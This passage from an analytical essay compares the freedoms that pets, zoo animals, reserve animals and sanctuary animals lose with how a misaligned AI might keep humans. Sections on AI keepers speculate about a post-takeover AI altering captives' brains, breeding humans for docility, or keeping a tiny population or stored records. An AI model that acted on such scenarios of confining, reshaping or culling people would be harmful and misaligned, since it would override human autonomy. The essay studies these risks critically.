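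Hospital records are weaker evidence than an experiment. The intact dogs were younger at their last visit, averaging just under five years compared with about five and a half for the neutered dogs, so they had less time to fall ill. Hart and colleagues checked this by looking only at dogs seen at eight or older. Among male golden retrievers the rates still differed, at 18% against 3%, though the numbers were small. They also tested so many combinations of breed, sex and age that a few of the differences are probably due to chance.

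Neutering also prevents some diseases. A female without a womb cannot develop pyometra, a womb infection that can be fatal. It had affected 2 to 7% of intact females in most of the breeds. Vets have long recommended neutering to prevent mammary tumours, but Arroube and Pereira cite a systematic review that found only weak evidence that it does.

### Whether owners may neuter a pet

Palmer, Corr and Sandøe (2012) argue in *Inconvenient Desires* that routinely neutering pets that have no chance to breed is ethically problematic, especially for male dogs, in which the added risk of serious disease may outweigh the benefits. *Unwanted Desires* (Corr, Sandøe and Palmer, 2017) summarises the argument as it applies to dogs.

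If only welfare matters, the pain of neutering a dog counts for little, because painkillers help and it soon passes. The health benefits may justify the surgery for females, but mostly not for males. Neutering also deprives a dog of the pleasures of sex and of raising young. But if the owner would prevent these anyway, an intact dog may become frustrated, which would leave it worse off than a neutered dog that isn't.

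If animals have rights, it is usually wrong to harm one for the benefit of others, so neutering a dog would have to be good for the dog itself. The philosopher David Boonin argued that neutering is a minor harm compared with bringing miserable puppies into the world. Corr and colleagues answer that a dog that never meets a mate will not produce puppies even if it is not neutered.

In *Complete bollocks*, Badman-King (2018) argues against their position, drawing partly on fieldwork about stray dogs in Romania, where many people resist neutering. Strays are a strong reason to neuter dogs that roam, but a much weaker one to neuter a dog that lives behind a fence in Oslo.

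The argument that neutering spares a dog frustration is a good one, but it depends on the owner's earlier decision that the dog will not mate. The owner then removes the organs that make the dog want to. The battery hen that Brambell describes, which never feels the urge to brood, is in a similar position.

Vets could also prevent litters by vasectomy, which is less drastic than castration because it leaves the male's hormones alone. But keepers have most pet, farm and zoo animals castrated, according to *Effects of castration and sterilization on baseline and response levels of cortisol*. The essay *The moral convenience of loving dogs* points out that a wish to prevent litters cannot explain this choice. Habit explains part of it, since castration is what most clinics offer. The owner's convenience probably explains more, because removing the hormones may also reduce mounting and roaming.

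### Breeding for looks

People find large eyes, round heads and short noses appealing, probably because human babies have them. Breeders have given pugs and bulldogs all three. Their skulls have shortened more than the soft tissue inside, so in many of these dogs the excess tissue partly blocks the airway.

McMillan and colleagues combined records of 584,734 British dogs from 18 sources, including vets, insurers and breed registries. Purebred dogs with flat faces had a median lifespan of 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 for those with medium-length faces and 12.1 for those with long ones. French bulldogs and bulldogs both had a median lifespan of 9.8 years, while border terriers had one of 14.2. Large dogs generally die younger than small ones, but French bulldogs are small, so their size doesn't explain their short lifespan.

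Purebred dogs in the study lived slightly longer than crossbreeds, with median lifespans of 12.7 and 12.0 years, so it doesn't show that pedigree breeding is harmful in general. Most earlier research had found that crossbreeds lived longer. Of the 155 breeds, 73 outlived the crossbreeds and 40 died younger. Owners may look after purebreds and crossbreeds differently, so the result is weak evidence that inbreeding is safe. The study does suggest that the danger depends heavily on which features breeders select.

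Owners' affection does little to correct the health problems that breeding causes. Rowena Packer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs. About a fifth of the dogs had needed surgery for a problem related to their body shape, yet 71% of the owners described their dog's health as very good or the best possible. Many seem to have regarded noisy breathing as normal for the breed. The owners were devoted to their dogs, and demand from people like them keeps breeders producing more.

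Some governments restrict harmful breeding. Norway's law forbids breeding that harms an animal's physical or mental functions. In October 2023 the country's highest court ruled by three votes to two that breeding Cavalier King Charles spaniels breaks this law (Supreme Court of Norway, *Breeding of the Cavalier King Charles spaniel is a violation*, 2023). The court allowed the breeding of English bulldogs under a specific programme. According to the Norwegian Kennel Club's *English Bulldogs can still be bred*, the programme requires the same health tests the club already used, so organised breeders will not have to change anything.

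Britain's Kennel Club objects that blanket bans fail to distinguish good breeding from bad. This is reasonable when a breed still has enough healthy dogs to breed from. If nearly all the breed's dogs carry the same defect, breeders would have to cross them with another breed, which kennel clubs have traditionally resisted.

The Netherlands has enforced limits on muzzle length since 2019 and aims for a muzzle at least half as long as the skull behind it. Since January 2026 it has also banned people from acquiring newly born hairless cats or cats with folded ears.

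The EU adopted its own rules in June 2026, after the Parliament had approved them by 558 votes to 35. The rules ban mating between close relatives and breeding for exaggerated features that seriously endanger health, according to the European Parliament's *Welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026). They also bar dogs and cats with such features from shows. But officials still have to define which features are excessive. According to a timetable from Gavinelli (2026), a European Commission official, the EU's food safety authority is to work on this in 2026, and further breeding rules are to follow in 2030 and 2036. A-LAW, a British association of animal welfare lawyers, had already warned in *EU Adopts New Rules on Dog and Cat Welfare and Traceability* that the effect would be unclear for some time.

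The regulation also bans breeders and sellers from cropping ears, docking tails or removing claws without a medical reason. The text that the Council of the EU (2026) published before signature defines mutilation as damage to a sensitive part of the body for reasons other than treatment or diagnosis, "except for neutering". A breeder may therefore still have a dog's testicles removed to stop it breeding.

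### Indoors and alone

About two thirds of pet cats in the United States live entirely indoors, whereas most British cats go outside. American vets and shelters usually recommend keeping cats indoors because of traffic, disease and predators such as coyotes. Conservationists also recommend this because cats kill more than a billion birds a year in the United States, though unowned cats kill most of those. British welfare charities generally regard going outside as good for cats. Owners in both countries love their cats, so affection alone does not require keeping them confined.

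An outdoor cat controls much of its day. It can hunt, avoid other cats and occasionally move in with a neighbour who feeds it better, but it may also be killed by a car.

Dogs have less choice, because most city dogs go out on a lead when somebody has time, and many spend the working day alone. Therese Rehn and Linda Keeling (2011) filmed twelve dogs left home alone for half an hour, two hours or four hours. The dogs mostly lay down and rested, but they greeted their owners more intensely after two hours than after half an hour. None had a history of problems when left alone, so dogs that bark or destroy furniture when their owners go out are probably more distressed than these dogs were.

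Swedish rules require owners to let dogs out at least every six hours during the day. Under the new EU regulation, dogs kept by breeders and sellers should have at least an hour outside each day. Its welfare rules do not cover ordinary owners, so a puppy's legal claim to a walk could weaken once it is sold.

Owners also tend to overfeed their pets, and more than half of American dogs and cats are overweight. In an experiment that Richard Kealy and colleagues published in 2002, 48 Labradors lived in pairs, and one dog in each pair got 25% less food than the other. The leaner dogs had a median lifespan of 13.0 years, compared with 11.2 for the others. An owner who enjoys giving treats can shorten a dog's life by nearly two years. Neutering may also contribute to obesity, though a 2019 Danish study found a higher risk only in neutered males.

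Perhaps three quarters of the world's dogs roam freely in villages and towns, often around people who feed them. They choose their own company, mate and raise puppies, as Schmidt's example of Tommy partly illustrates. But their puppies are much less likely to grow up than a puppy in a Norwegian flat, which has far fewer freedoms. Manabi Paul and colleagues (2016) followed 364 puppies of free-ranging dogs in West Bengal and found that only 19% survived to breeding age. Human activity contributed to nearly two thirds of the deaths.

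### Abandonment and shelters

The bond protects a pet only as long as the owner wants to keep the animal. An owner may move house, run out of money, have a baby or grow tired of the barking. In most countries the owner can then give the animal up, and the animal has no say. American shelters and rescue organisations took in about 2.8 million dogs and cats in the first half of 2025, about 4% fewer than a year earlier, according to the data group Shelter Animals Count. Many were strays rather than pets handed over by their owners.

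The same group estimates that shelters killed about 334,000 dogs and 273,000 cats in 2024, or about one for every ten that arrived. Some were dying or dangerous, but many were healthy surplus animals. Shelters killed about one dog for every 270 pet dogs in the country. At that rate, over twelve years, a typical dog's lifetime, they would kill more than one dog in twenty-five.

American shelters killed more than ten million dogs and cats a year in the early 1970s. Neutering probably accounts for much of the decline since then, although more people also began adopting from shelters. Other countries have used laws to avoid killing on this scale. Germany forbids killing an animal without a reasonable cause, and Italy has banned the routine killing of strays since 1991. Keeping animals for company therefore doesn't require shelters that kill. But a German dog whose owner gives it up still loses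 its home and may wait years in a kennel for a new one.

### Dominance and mutual benefit

The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan gave the best-known critical account of pet-keeping in *Dominance and Affection* (1984). He argued that affection softens dominance without replacing it, and called affection "dominance with a human face". In his view, dominance produces a pet when it is combined with affection and a victim when it is not. His examples include goldfish with bulging eyes, miniature trees and lapdogs. They also include people whose keepers could be fond of them and still treat them as ornaments, such as the dwarfs whom European rulers kept at court and the Black children whom rich English families dressed up as pages.

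Others see pet-keeping as a bargain that benefits both sides. The science writer Stephen Budiansky argued in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) that the ancestors of domestic animals did better living near people than they would have alone. Dogs now number in the hundreds of millions, while only a few hundred thousand wolves remain. But population size is a poor measure of benefit to individual dogs, since broiler chickens are even more numerous despite their poor welfare.

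A stronger defence is that a well-kept dog has a good life, with food, safety and company that it plainly enjoys. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka accept that people and domestic animals can live together, but they would treat companion animals as fellow citizens with basic rights, including a right not to be killed (Palmer, 2013, *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?*).

Tuan and the defenders of pet-keeping can both be right, because he mainly describes the owner's power and they mainly describe the animal's welfare. Sparrow likewise objected to a friendly AI because good treatment does not end domination. Unlike the idea of a bargain, Tuan's account also explains why owners are generous with food, medical care and cuddles, which strengthen the bond, but much less willing to allow sex, roaming and noise, which interfere with it.

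### An AI that likes having humans around

An AI that was fond of people would probably treat them far better than one that wanted them for data or labour. It would have reason to cure their diseases and lengthen their lives, and it might mind losing a particular person. But if it wanted only company, a few thousand people might be enough.

A misaligned AI that kept people for company could be attached to them without being kind to them. An attached keeper wants to have someone around, while a kind one gives weight to what that person wants, even when this makes the person worse company. The two motives are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same behaviour, such as taking a sick dog to the vet.

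Kindness and attachment lead to different treatment when the kept being wants something that would spoil the relationship. Suppose a woman kept by an AI is miserable and wants to leave. A kind AI would have a reason to let her go, but one that was only attached to her could instead give her a nicer house, or alter her brain so that she no longer wanted to leave. Altering her would solve the problem permanently, and she might sincerely say afterwards that she was happy. Owners follow similar logic when they neuter a frustrated dog.

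Selective breeding could do the same to later generations. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes, choosing parents only by how tamely they behaved towards people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that 18% of pups by the tenth generation, and 35% by the twentieth, belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. Other researchers have since pointed out that the first foxes were not wild, since they came from fur farms where people had already bred them for decades, but the increase in tameness is still impressive.

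Something similar happened to dogs, though much of it was probably unplanned. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues (2019) found that dogs have a well-developed muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, making them look sad and childlike, while wolves have little more than a few fibres there. Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues (2017) linked dogs' friendliness to changes in a region of their DNA. People with Williams syndrome, who are often exceptionally trusting and sociable, are missing part of the corresponding human region. The study was small, and many genes affect temperament, but it suggests that human friendliness also has genetic causes that an AI could alter.

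The essay *Are we the Wolves now?* imagines an AI breeding humans as humans bred wolves. The AI might favour people who were docile, calm or good at one task, and it could use gene editing to avoid waiting many generations. The essay suggests that such people might suffer less than people do today, and asks whether they could question their situation. A reader replied that an AI could also shape people by conditioning, which would work on people already alive.

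If the AI cared only about having pleasant humans around, it would have little reason not to breed them for pleasantness. The resulting people might be healthy and cheerful, but the AI would have chosen their wishes to suit itself. Its tastes also might not resemble an ordinary dog owner's. Developers train today's AI systems partly by rewarding answers that users like, so an AI might come to enjoy people who are very easy to please. It could then breed for that trait, as pug breeders selected for flat faces.

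This outcome isn't certain, because most owners don't redesign the dog they have. They love it with its faults, and many would refuse a more obedient replacement. An AI that was attached to particular people as they were might likewise choose not to change them. That would protect people alive at the time better than their descendants, since even devoted owners often choose their next puppy for its looks.

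### Which freedoms pet-keeping takes away

Owners nearly everywhere deny pets control over mating and raising young. Americans mostly neuter their pets and Norwegians mostly use leads and fences, but few dogs in either country choose a mate. When a pet has a litter, the owner usually gives or sells the young to other households within a few months. Free-ranging village dogs are an exception, though people control so little of these dogs' lives that they barely count as keepers.

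A pet can also lose its home if its owner changes their mind about keeping it. Laws against cruelty and abandonment limit what an owner may do, but no country gives a dog a right to stay in its home.

Dogs are also not free to leave, at least in cities, and humans have influenced their inherited form for thousands of years. Cats have fared better in both respects, since many roam and most do not belong to a pedigree breed.

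Whether a pet keeps an intact body depends mainly on local custom, as Norway and Sweden show. How much it can choose its company and control its day depends on the owner, and a cat with a cat flap can do much more of both than a dog that spends eight hours alone in a flat. Owners provide care and a full lifespan more reliably than farmers or laboratories do, except when they have chosen a breed whose shape shortens its life.

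## Species kept from extinction

Conservation breeders keep animals because each one carries part of a lineage that might otherwise die out. A tiger with no relatives in other zoos may matter a great deal to a breeding programme, while an equally healthy tiger with nine siblings hardly matters, because its siblings carry much the same genes. Preservation is rarely a zoo's only motive, since zoos also want visitors and some do research, but it strongly influences which animals breed and which become surplus.

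Captive breeding has saved some species. The Arabian oryx, a white desert antelope, disappeared from the wild in 1972. In 1982 conservationists released captive-bred oryx in Oman. Poaching has been heavy since then, but about a thousand oryx now live wild across the region.

### How zoos decide which animals breed

A small, closed population loses genetic variety by chance. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so a rare variant vanishes if its few carriers happen not to pass it on. Eventually relatives have to mate with each other, and their offspring tend to be less healthy and less fertile. To slow this, zoos that keep the same species manage those animals as one population. A coordinator maintains the family tree and recommends which animals should breed, with which partners and in which zoo.

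The coordinator relies mainly on mean kinship, which is an animal's average kinship with the whole population, including itself. The kinship of two animals is the chance that a copy of a gene picked at random from one and a copy of the same gene picked at random from the other both descend from a single copy in an ancestor. Unrelated animals have a kinship of 0. A parent and its offspring, or two full siblings, have a kinship of 0.25. An animal's kinship with itself is 0.5, because it has two copies of each gene and the second pick has an even chance of landing on the same copy as the first.

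Suppose a population consists of two unrelated parents, their son and daughter, and one unrelated female.

| | Father | Mother | Son | Daughter | Unrelated female | Mean kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mother | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Son | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Daughter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated female | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

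Gene diversity is one minus the population's average mean kinship. The five values in the last column average 0.20, so gene diversity is 0.80, which means the population has kept 80% of the genetic variety in the wild population its founders came from.

The unrelated female is first in line to breed because no other animal carries her genes, and the son and daughter are last because their parents already carry all their genes. *Integrating molecular information in conservation breeding programmes* (2013) explains that giving priority to animals with low mean kinship evens out the founders' contributions and reduces the risk of losing rare variants. If there is room for one more birth, a calf of the father and the unrelated female would raise gene diversity to about 0.81. A third calf from the original pair would lower it to 0.79, and a calf of the son and daughter would lower it to 0.77.

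Deaths also affect gene diversity unevenly. It falls to 0.72 if the unrelated female dies but rises to 0.81 if the son dies, because his genes only duplicated his parents'. The parents will die eventually, so a coordinator wants some offspring from every pair but has little use for a fourth or fifth.

Most breeding programmes aim to keep 90% of gene diversity for at least a century, and many will miss the target. The American zoo association (AZA, 2014) counted 98 river hippos in its breeding plan, with a gene diversity of 94.72%, and projected that this would fall to 90% in 53 years. The planners knew only about half of the hippos' ancestry, so the diversity figures are approximate.

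Conservation breeders try to preserve genetic diversity without selecting for any particular trait, which is almost the opposite of how people breed broilers or pugs. Biologists who bred white-footed mice for twenty generations found that choosing pairs by mean kinship preserved more genetic variety than random mating or selecting for docility. Zoo animals still adapt somewhat to captivity, since those that cope well with it leave more young. Some zoos also used to inbreed white tigers because visitors liked them. But a serious conservation programme protects an animal's inherited traits better than any other keeper who controls breeding.

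### Contraception or killing

Zoo animals have few predators and plenty of food, so their numbers soon outgrow their enclosures. If a group's size stays steady, it equals the number of births per year multiplied by the average number of years an animal stays. If a zoo keeps a group of 25 baboons and five are born each year, the average baboon can stay only five years before it is moved or dies. For every baboon to stay 25 years, only one can be born each year.

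A zoo with nowhere to send its surplus animals has to restrict births or kill some of the animals. American zoos mostly use contraception or keep the sexes apart. Many European zoos let animals breed and then kill some of them. The European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA)'s *Position Statement on Management Euthanasia/Culling* (2023) defines the practice as humane killing for non-medical reasons. Nobody publishes a full count. *Petitioning against current EAZA policies on managing captive animal populations*, a campaigners' petition, gives a rough estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 animals a year, which it attributes to EAZA's former director.

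When contraception keeps a zoo population from breeding often, the population ages, and females that go too long without young may become infertile. Powell's *The Role of Management Euthanasia in Population Sustainability and Animal Welfare* cites emerging evidence that more regular breeding could make American zoo populations healthier, though it would also fill zoos' limited space. The University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos* reports that researchers are calling on zoos to let animals reproduce naturally and cull the surplus. They argue that this would improve welfare, preserve breeding populations and reduce zoos' carbon footprint. Zoos can also feed the carcasses to their carnivores and buy less meat.

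The best-known case is Marius, a healthy two-year-old giraffe that Copenhagen Zoo killed in February 2014. Staff dissected him in front of visitors, including children, and fed much of him to the lions. Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, explained that Marius's genes were already common in the European breeding programme. He also argued that contraceptives have side effects and deprive animals of the chance to raise young.

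More than 20,000 people had signed a petition to save Marius, and several places had offered to take him, including Yorkshire Wildlife Park in England, which already had his brother. Copenhagen Zoo answered that the park should keep the space for a giraffe with rarer genes. Critics replied that a zoo which chooses to breed an animal is responsible for it afterwards. The zoo's answer is consistent with managing animals by mean kinship, but only if a more valuable giraffe needed the space. It also shows that an animal's own life counts for little once the programme has enough copies of its genes.

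Nuremberg Zoo had fewer alternatives when it killed twelve healthy Guinea baboons on 29 July 2025. Its group had grown to 43 in an enclosure for 25 adults and their young. The zoo said that staff and outside scientists used decision trees to choose three males and nine females. They considered the group's age structure and sex ratio, each animal's training, and whether it was nursing, and they excluded pregnant females. The zoo gave tissue samples to researchers and fed the meat to its predators.

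Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management* describes what the zoo had tried first. The zoo had given females contraceptives meant to be temporary, but the females stayed infertile, so it stopped in 2018. Sterilising most of the males would not have helped, because one fertile male can mate with every female. Since 2011 only two zoos had taken any of its baboons, 16 in all. The zoo had expanded the enclosure in 2009 and said that expanding it again would only postpone the problem and take space from endangered species such as gorillas and harpy eagles.

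A Welsh sanctuary might have taken some of the baboons, but the two sides disagree about whether it made a real offer. The zoo says the sanctuary never answered its questions about space and housing, and that the sanctuary's director called the questionnaire "appalling" and "insulting".

The German Animal Welfare Federation's *Baboon killing* argues that the zoo created the overcrowding itself and lacked the "reasonable cause" that German law requires for killing the animals. It also points out that nobody intended to release them. The zoo accepts that no release is planned, because the baboons' West African habitat is not safe enough, but it describes the 278 Guinea baboons in European zoos as a reserve in case that changes. Laura Zodrow of the campaign group Pro Wildlife called the killing avoidable, according to PBS's *German zoo faces protests after killing 12 healthy baboons*.

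A year after the killing of baboons at Nuremberg's zoo, prosecutors had received nearly 800 criminal complaints and were still investigating, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ein Jahr nach der Pavian-Tötung in Nürnberg* (2026). idowa's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026) reports that the zoo's director, Dag Encke, hopes for a ruling on whether zoos may kill healthy animals at all.

The zoo is probably right that baboons benefit from mating and raising young, and that overcrowding led to more fights and bites. But space was short partly because the zoo preferred to use it for other threatened species. It could have kept fewer species and let more of its animals grow old. A keeper trying to save lineages will tend to use extra space for another lineage.

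### How long zoo animals live

*Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. It measured the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. That age was higher in zoos for 84% of species, including every carnivore. The measure therefore leaves out the males that zoos kill in their first year, mostly deer, antelope and their relatives.

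Species that breed fast and die young in the wild gained the most from living in zoos, because zoos protect them from predators, hunger and disease. Slower-living species gained less, and some aged faster in zoos than in the wild. The comparison used only generations whose members had all died, so for long-lived species it mostly reflects how zoos kept animals decades ago.

Elephants did especially badly. Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (2008), used records of more than 4,500 elephants. Zoo-born African females had a median lifespan of 16.9 years. In Kenya's Amboseli National Park, the median was 56.0 years for females that died of natural causes, and 35.9 years when deaths caused by people were included. Captive-born Asian females had a median lifespan of 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 years in the Burmese timber industry.

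The African zoo figure is uncertain because the researchers could not put an upper limit on it. The Asian comparison is more informative because the timber elephants were also captive and had to haul logs. But they typically spend their nights foraging in the forest. Clubb and colleagues suspect that stress, obesity or both shorten lives in zoos. Asian elephants were also more likely to die in the four years after a move between zoos. Breeding programmes often move animals to pair suitable mates, so efforts to preserve the lineage may have killed some elephants.

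Zoos can get better at keeping animals alive. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions* (2023) found that females of four species, including polar bears and bottlenose dolphins, now live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild. Before 1990, most of these species survived about equally well in both.

Captive animals that live longer may not be healthier. In *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a median lifespan of about 20.7 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. They also took blood from 64 males and examined chemical marks on the DNA that change with age. Judged by these marks, the zoo penguins were 2.6 to 6.5 years older than wild penguins of the same age. Well-fed, inactive penguins seem to age faster but survive longer because predators don't kill them when they become frail.

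### Reserves

A reserve preserves a species by protecting its habitat. An elephant in Amboseli chooses her company, finds mates, raises her calves for years and decides where to spend the day. She may also starve in a drought or die of an infected wound that a zoo vet could treat.

Reserves withhold care even in rich countries. In the winter of 1981–82, an eye infection blinded many bighorn sheep in Yellowstone National Park, and some fell off cliffs or starved. The park's managers let the disease run its course because they wanted natural processes to continue, and about 60% of the herd died.

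The Oostvaardersplassen, a reserve near Amsterdam, applied a similar policy to cattle, horses and deer behind a fence. The animals faced much of the hardship of living wild, but the fence kept them from looking for food elsewhere. In the hard winter of 2017–18 about 3,000 died, most of them shot by rangers before they could starve. People threw hay over the fence, and the province later decided to keep the herds smaller.

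Some reserves provide more care. Vets in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo treat mountain gorillas for snare wounds and serious infections. In 2011 Martha Robbins and colleagues reported that groups with this care and daily protection had grown by about 4% a year over several decades, while groups without it had slowly shrunk. Only about a thousand mountain gorillas are alive, so each one matters to the subspecies' survival, and few reserves would do as much for an animal whose species numbered in the millions.

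Protection also tends to stop at a reserve's boundary. When Yellowstone bison walk into Montana in winter, hunters shoot some, and officials capture others and send them to slaughter, partly because ranchers fear disease. In some winters this has killed more than a thousand. Inside reserves, managers sometimes kill animals or remove parts of their bodies to carry out a conservation plan. Rangers in South Africa's Kruger National Park killed more than 14,000 elephants between 1967 and 1994, fearing that the herds would destroy habitat other species needed. Rhino reserves often saw off horns to deter poachers. In 2025 Timothy Kuiper and colleagues found that this had reduced poaching by about 78% in reserves around Kruger, so most of the rhinos were probably better off without their horns.

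### Frozen cells

A keeper who values only a lineage may not need a living animal. Since the 1970s, San Diego's Frozen Zoo has collected living cells from more than 10,000 animals and stored them in liquid nitrogen. The collection includes cells from the po'ouli, a Hawaiian songbird. The last known po'ouli died in captivity in 2004, and nobody has seen one since.

Frozen cells can also help living populations. All the black-footed ferrets in the American breeding programme descended from seven animals until scientists cloned Willa, a ferret that had died in 1988. Willa had no living descendants, so, like the unrelated female in the worked example, she had genes that no living ferret carried. This made her more valuable than almost any living ferret by the measure that matters to the programme. Her first clone was born in 2020, and another had kits in 2024.

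Nobody yet knows how to produce a living po'ouli from its frozen cells, and birds that learn their songs from older birds could not do so if only frozen cells survived. Conservationists generally see freezing as a backup for living populations. Still, it requires no enclosure, food or keeper for each animal, and it never produces surplus animals.

### Which species people save

People choose which kinds of animal to save, often at the expense of others. Barred owls spread from eastern North America to the Pacific coast during the twentieth century and began to displace the rarer northern spotted owl. In a trial that David Wiens and colleagues published in 2021, spotted owl numbers almost stopped falling where researchers removed barred owls, but fell by about 12% a year where they did not. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over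 thirty years.

There is good evidence that killing barred owls helps spotted owls. But a barred owl loses as much by dying as a spotted owl does, and it dies because its species is common. Animal welfare groups object to the number killed and doubt that the shooting could ever stop, since more barred owls would move in.

Conservation strongly favors large, attractive mammals and birds over frogs and beetles, and a species can be in danger of extinction without getting help. In 2025 Benoit Guénard and colleagues examined about 14,600 conservation projects and found that about 83% of the money went to vertebrates, although most animal species are invertebrates. Almost 30% went to species that were not threatened.

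### Humans as heritage

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that an AI would preserve people as people preserve nature. They say an AI is unlikely to have such a drive, because it will probably have strange desires of its own. Even a humanlike drive, they add, would be mixed up with all the AI's other preferences, and they point out that people preserve nature unevenly, fighting to protect pandas while the giant earwig dies out in obscurity.

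People with perfect technology might not leave screwworm flies as they are. The larvae eat into living flesh, and an engineer might make them numb their hosts first, or alter similar parasites to lay their eggs in plants. An AI might find some human states of mind, such as loneliness or the enjoyment of music, just as repellent, and breed people who lack them.

Zoo breeding is evidence against part of this argument. Conservation breeders have more control over the animals than anyone else in conservation, yet they try hard not to change them. An AI with similar values might leave human nature alone. But the treatment of screwworms supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Conservation breeders only work with species that somebody has already decided to save, and few people wanted to preserve screwworms. The United States eliminated them from its territory in the twentieth century by releasing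 sterilised males.

Even an AI that wanted people unchanged might want very few of them. A population loses about 1/(2*N*) of its gene diversity in each generation, where *N* is its effective size, the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate. Twenty-five unrelated people would start with 98% of humanity's gene diversity. If their effective size stayed at 25 and each generation took 25 years, they would lose another 2% in each of a century's four generations, leaving 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Real populations have smaller effective sizes than their headcounts. In the hippo plan, the effective size is about one third of the headcount. At that ratio, the AI would need roughly 75 people to meet the usual zoo target of keeping 90% of gene diversity for a century.

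An AI might want to preserve languages, cities and customs as well as genes, which would require keeping many more people. It could then have a reason to prevent change, since a culture that keeps developing soon stops being the one the AI wanted to preserve. People might have to keep living as their ancestors did in the year of the takeover.

Keeping records would take the fewest resources. As discussed above, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI interested in history might store people's brains or a description of their atoms. In the same article, If Anyone Builds It gives what they consider the most plausible story in which humans go on living after an AI takeover. The AI keeps records of the people it has killed, and much later its probes meet aliens who want to buy a copy. The aliens then run digital humans in an "alien zoo" for their own purposes, and those humans could debate whether everyone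 had really died.

The frozen po'ouli cells make it less far-fetched that an AI might preserve humans as stored records. Those records could preserve people far more completely than San Diego's frozen cells preserve birds, and the AI could indefinitely postpone deciding whether to revive anyone. But conservationists freeze cells mainly because living populations are in trouble, and they usually prefer living animals when they can have them. An AI that valued human history as still unfolding would also need living people.

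Musk makes roughly that argument. In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said to him that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not helping chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that people "have made protected zones for chimpanzees" and have chosen not to exterminate them. When Patel asked whether this was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation. He argued that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a minuscule number of extra robots and would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

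Musk had earlier used the same comparison as a warning. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that after becoming much smarter than other primates, humans pushed them into "a very small habitat".

The decline of chimpanzees fits the warning better. There may have been a million or more in 1900. The species is now endangered, and current estimates range from about 170,000 to 300,000. In 2017 Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues estimated that western chimpanzees had declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014. Two years later Stefanie Heinicke and colleagues estimated that only 17% of the remaining western chimpanzees lived in national parks or other highly protected areas.

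Musk is right that people could have exterminated chimpanzees and have not. But farming, mining, hunting and disease reduced their numbers without anyone having to want that. Much of the decline happened after people had set up reserves and passed laws to protect chimpanzees. An AI could enforce a reserve far better than an underfunded park service can, so it might protect people more reliably if it cared to. But a reserve can be much smaller than the area its inhabitants had before, and chimpanzees had no say in where people drew the boundaries.

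### Which freedoms conservation takes away

Zoos consistently prevent animals from leaving. They also decide which animals live together, and a coordinator may move an animal away from its companions because another zoo needs its genes. Nearly all managed programmes control mating. Even where animals choose partners within a group, as at Nuremberg, keepers decide who belongs to the group and how many young it can have. The animals also lack security, since they may become surplus when their relatives breed well, or be stranded like captive whales whose park has closed.

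Zoos reliably provide food and treatment, and serious breeding programmes try not to change the animals' inherited traits. Zoos leave most animals' bodies intact, although some still remove part of a flamingo's wing to stop it from flying away. Whether an animal lives a full lifespan depends more on local policy, because some zoos limit animal numbers by preventing births and others by killing some of the animals.

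Reserves leave animals free to choose companions and mates, raise their young and decide how to spend their day. Rich and poor reserves alike consistently withhold care, with exceptions such as mountain gorillas. Animals in reserves also lack security, because managers can cull them for the sake of another species and governments can shrink or abolish the reserve. Some reserves have fences, and in many others animals can leave but lose their protection when they do.

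## Animals kept for their own good in sanctuaries

A sanctuary takes in animals that other keepers have mistreated or no longer want, and usually looks after them until they die. Its staff don't need data, meat or rare genes from the animals. Staff often grow fond of the animals, but they will keep feeding a goat that never lets anyone near it. If sanctuaries also withhold a freedom, the self-interest of other keepers can't be the only reason animals lack it.

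### Retired research chimpanzees

In 2000 the US Congress created a sanctuary system for chimpanzees that the government owned and no longer needed for research. Chimp Haven, in Louisiana, won the contract to run a national sanctuary in 2002, according to Lincoln Park Zoo's *Zoo Partner Chimp Haven Receives Final Alamogordo Chimps*. Karmactive's *Chimpanzee Transfer Ends as 23 Research Chimps Relocate from Alamogordo Lab* reports that the National Institutes of Health pays 75% of the cost of lifelong care. Chimp Haven raises the rest.

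The chimpanzees get expert care and join large social groups. Some groups have several acres of woodland to climb and forage in, enclosed by walls and a moat. Staff decide which chimpanzees live together and give the males vasectomies, though these have occasionally failed and a baby has been born.

The NIH stopped invasive research on chimpanzees about a decade ago, and Greenfieldboyce (2025) reports that almost all of the roughly 300 it owned or supported have since moved to Chimp Haven. In 2019 the NIH decided to leave 44 at a facility in Alamogordo, New Mexico, because it considered them too frail to travel. The Hastings Center's *Not-So-Golden Years for NIH's Retired Chimpanzees* called the decision disappointing for those who wanted them to have the freedom of a sanctuary. Officials reversed it in 2024 after learning that most of the staff planned to retire or leave, which put the animals'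 care in doubt (Michigan Public, 2024). Only a little over twenty were left when they moved in 2025, and most of the others had presumably died.

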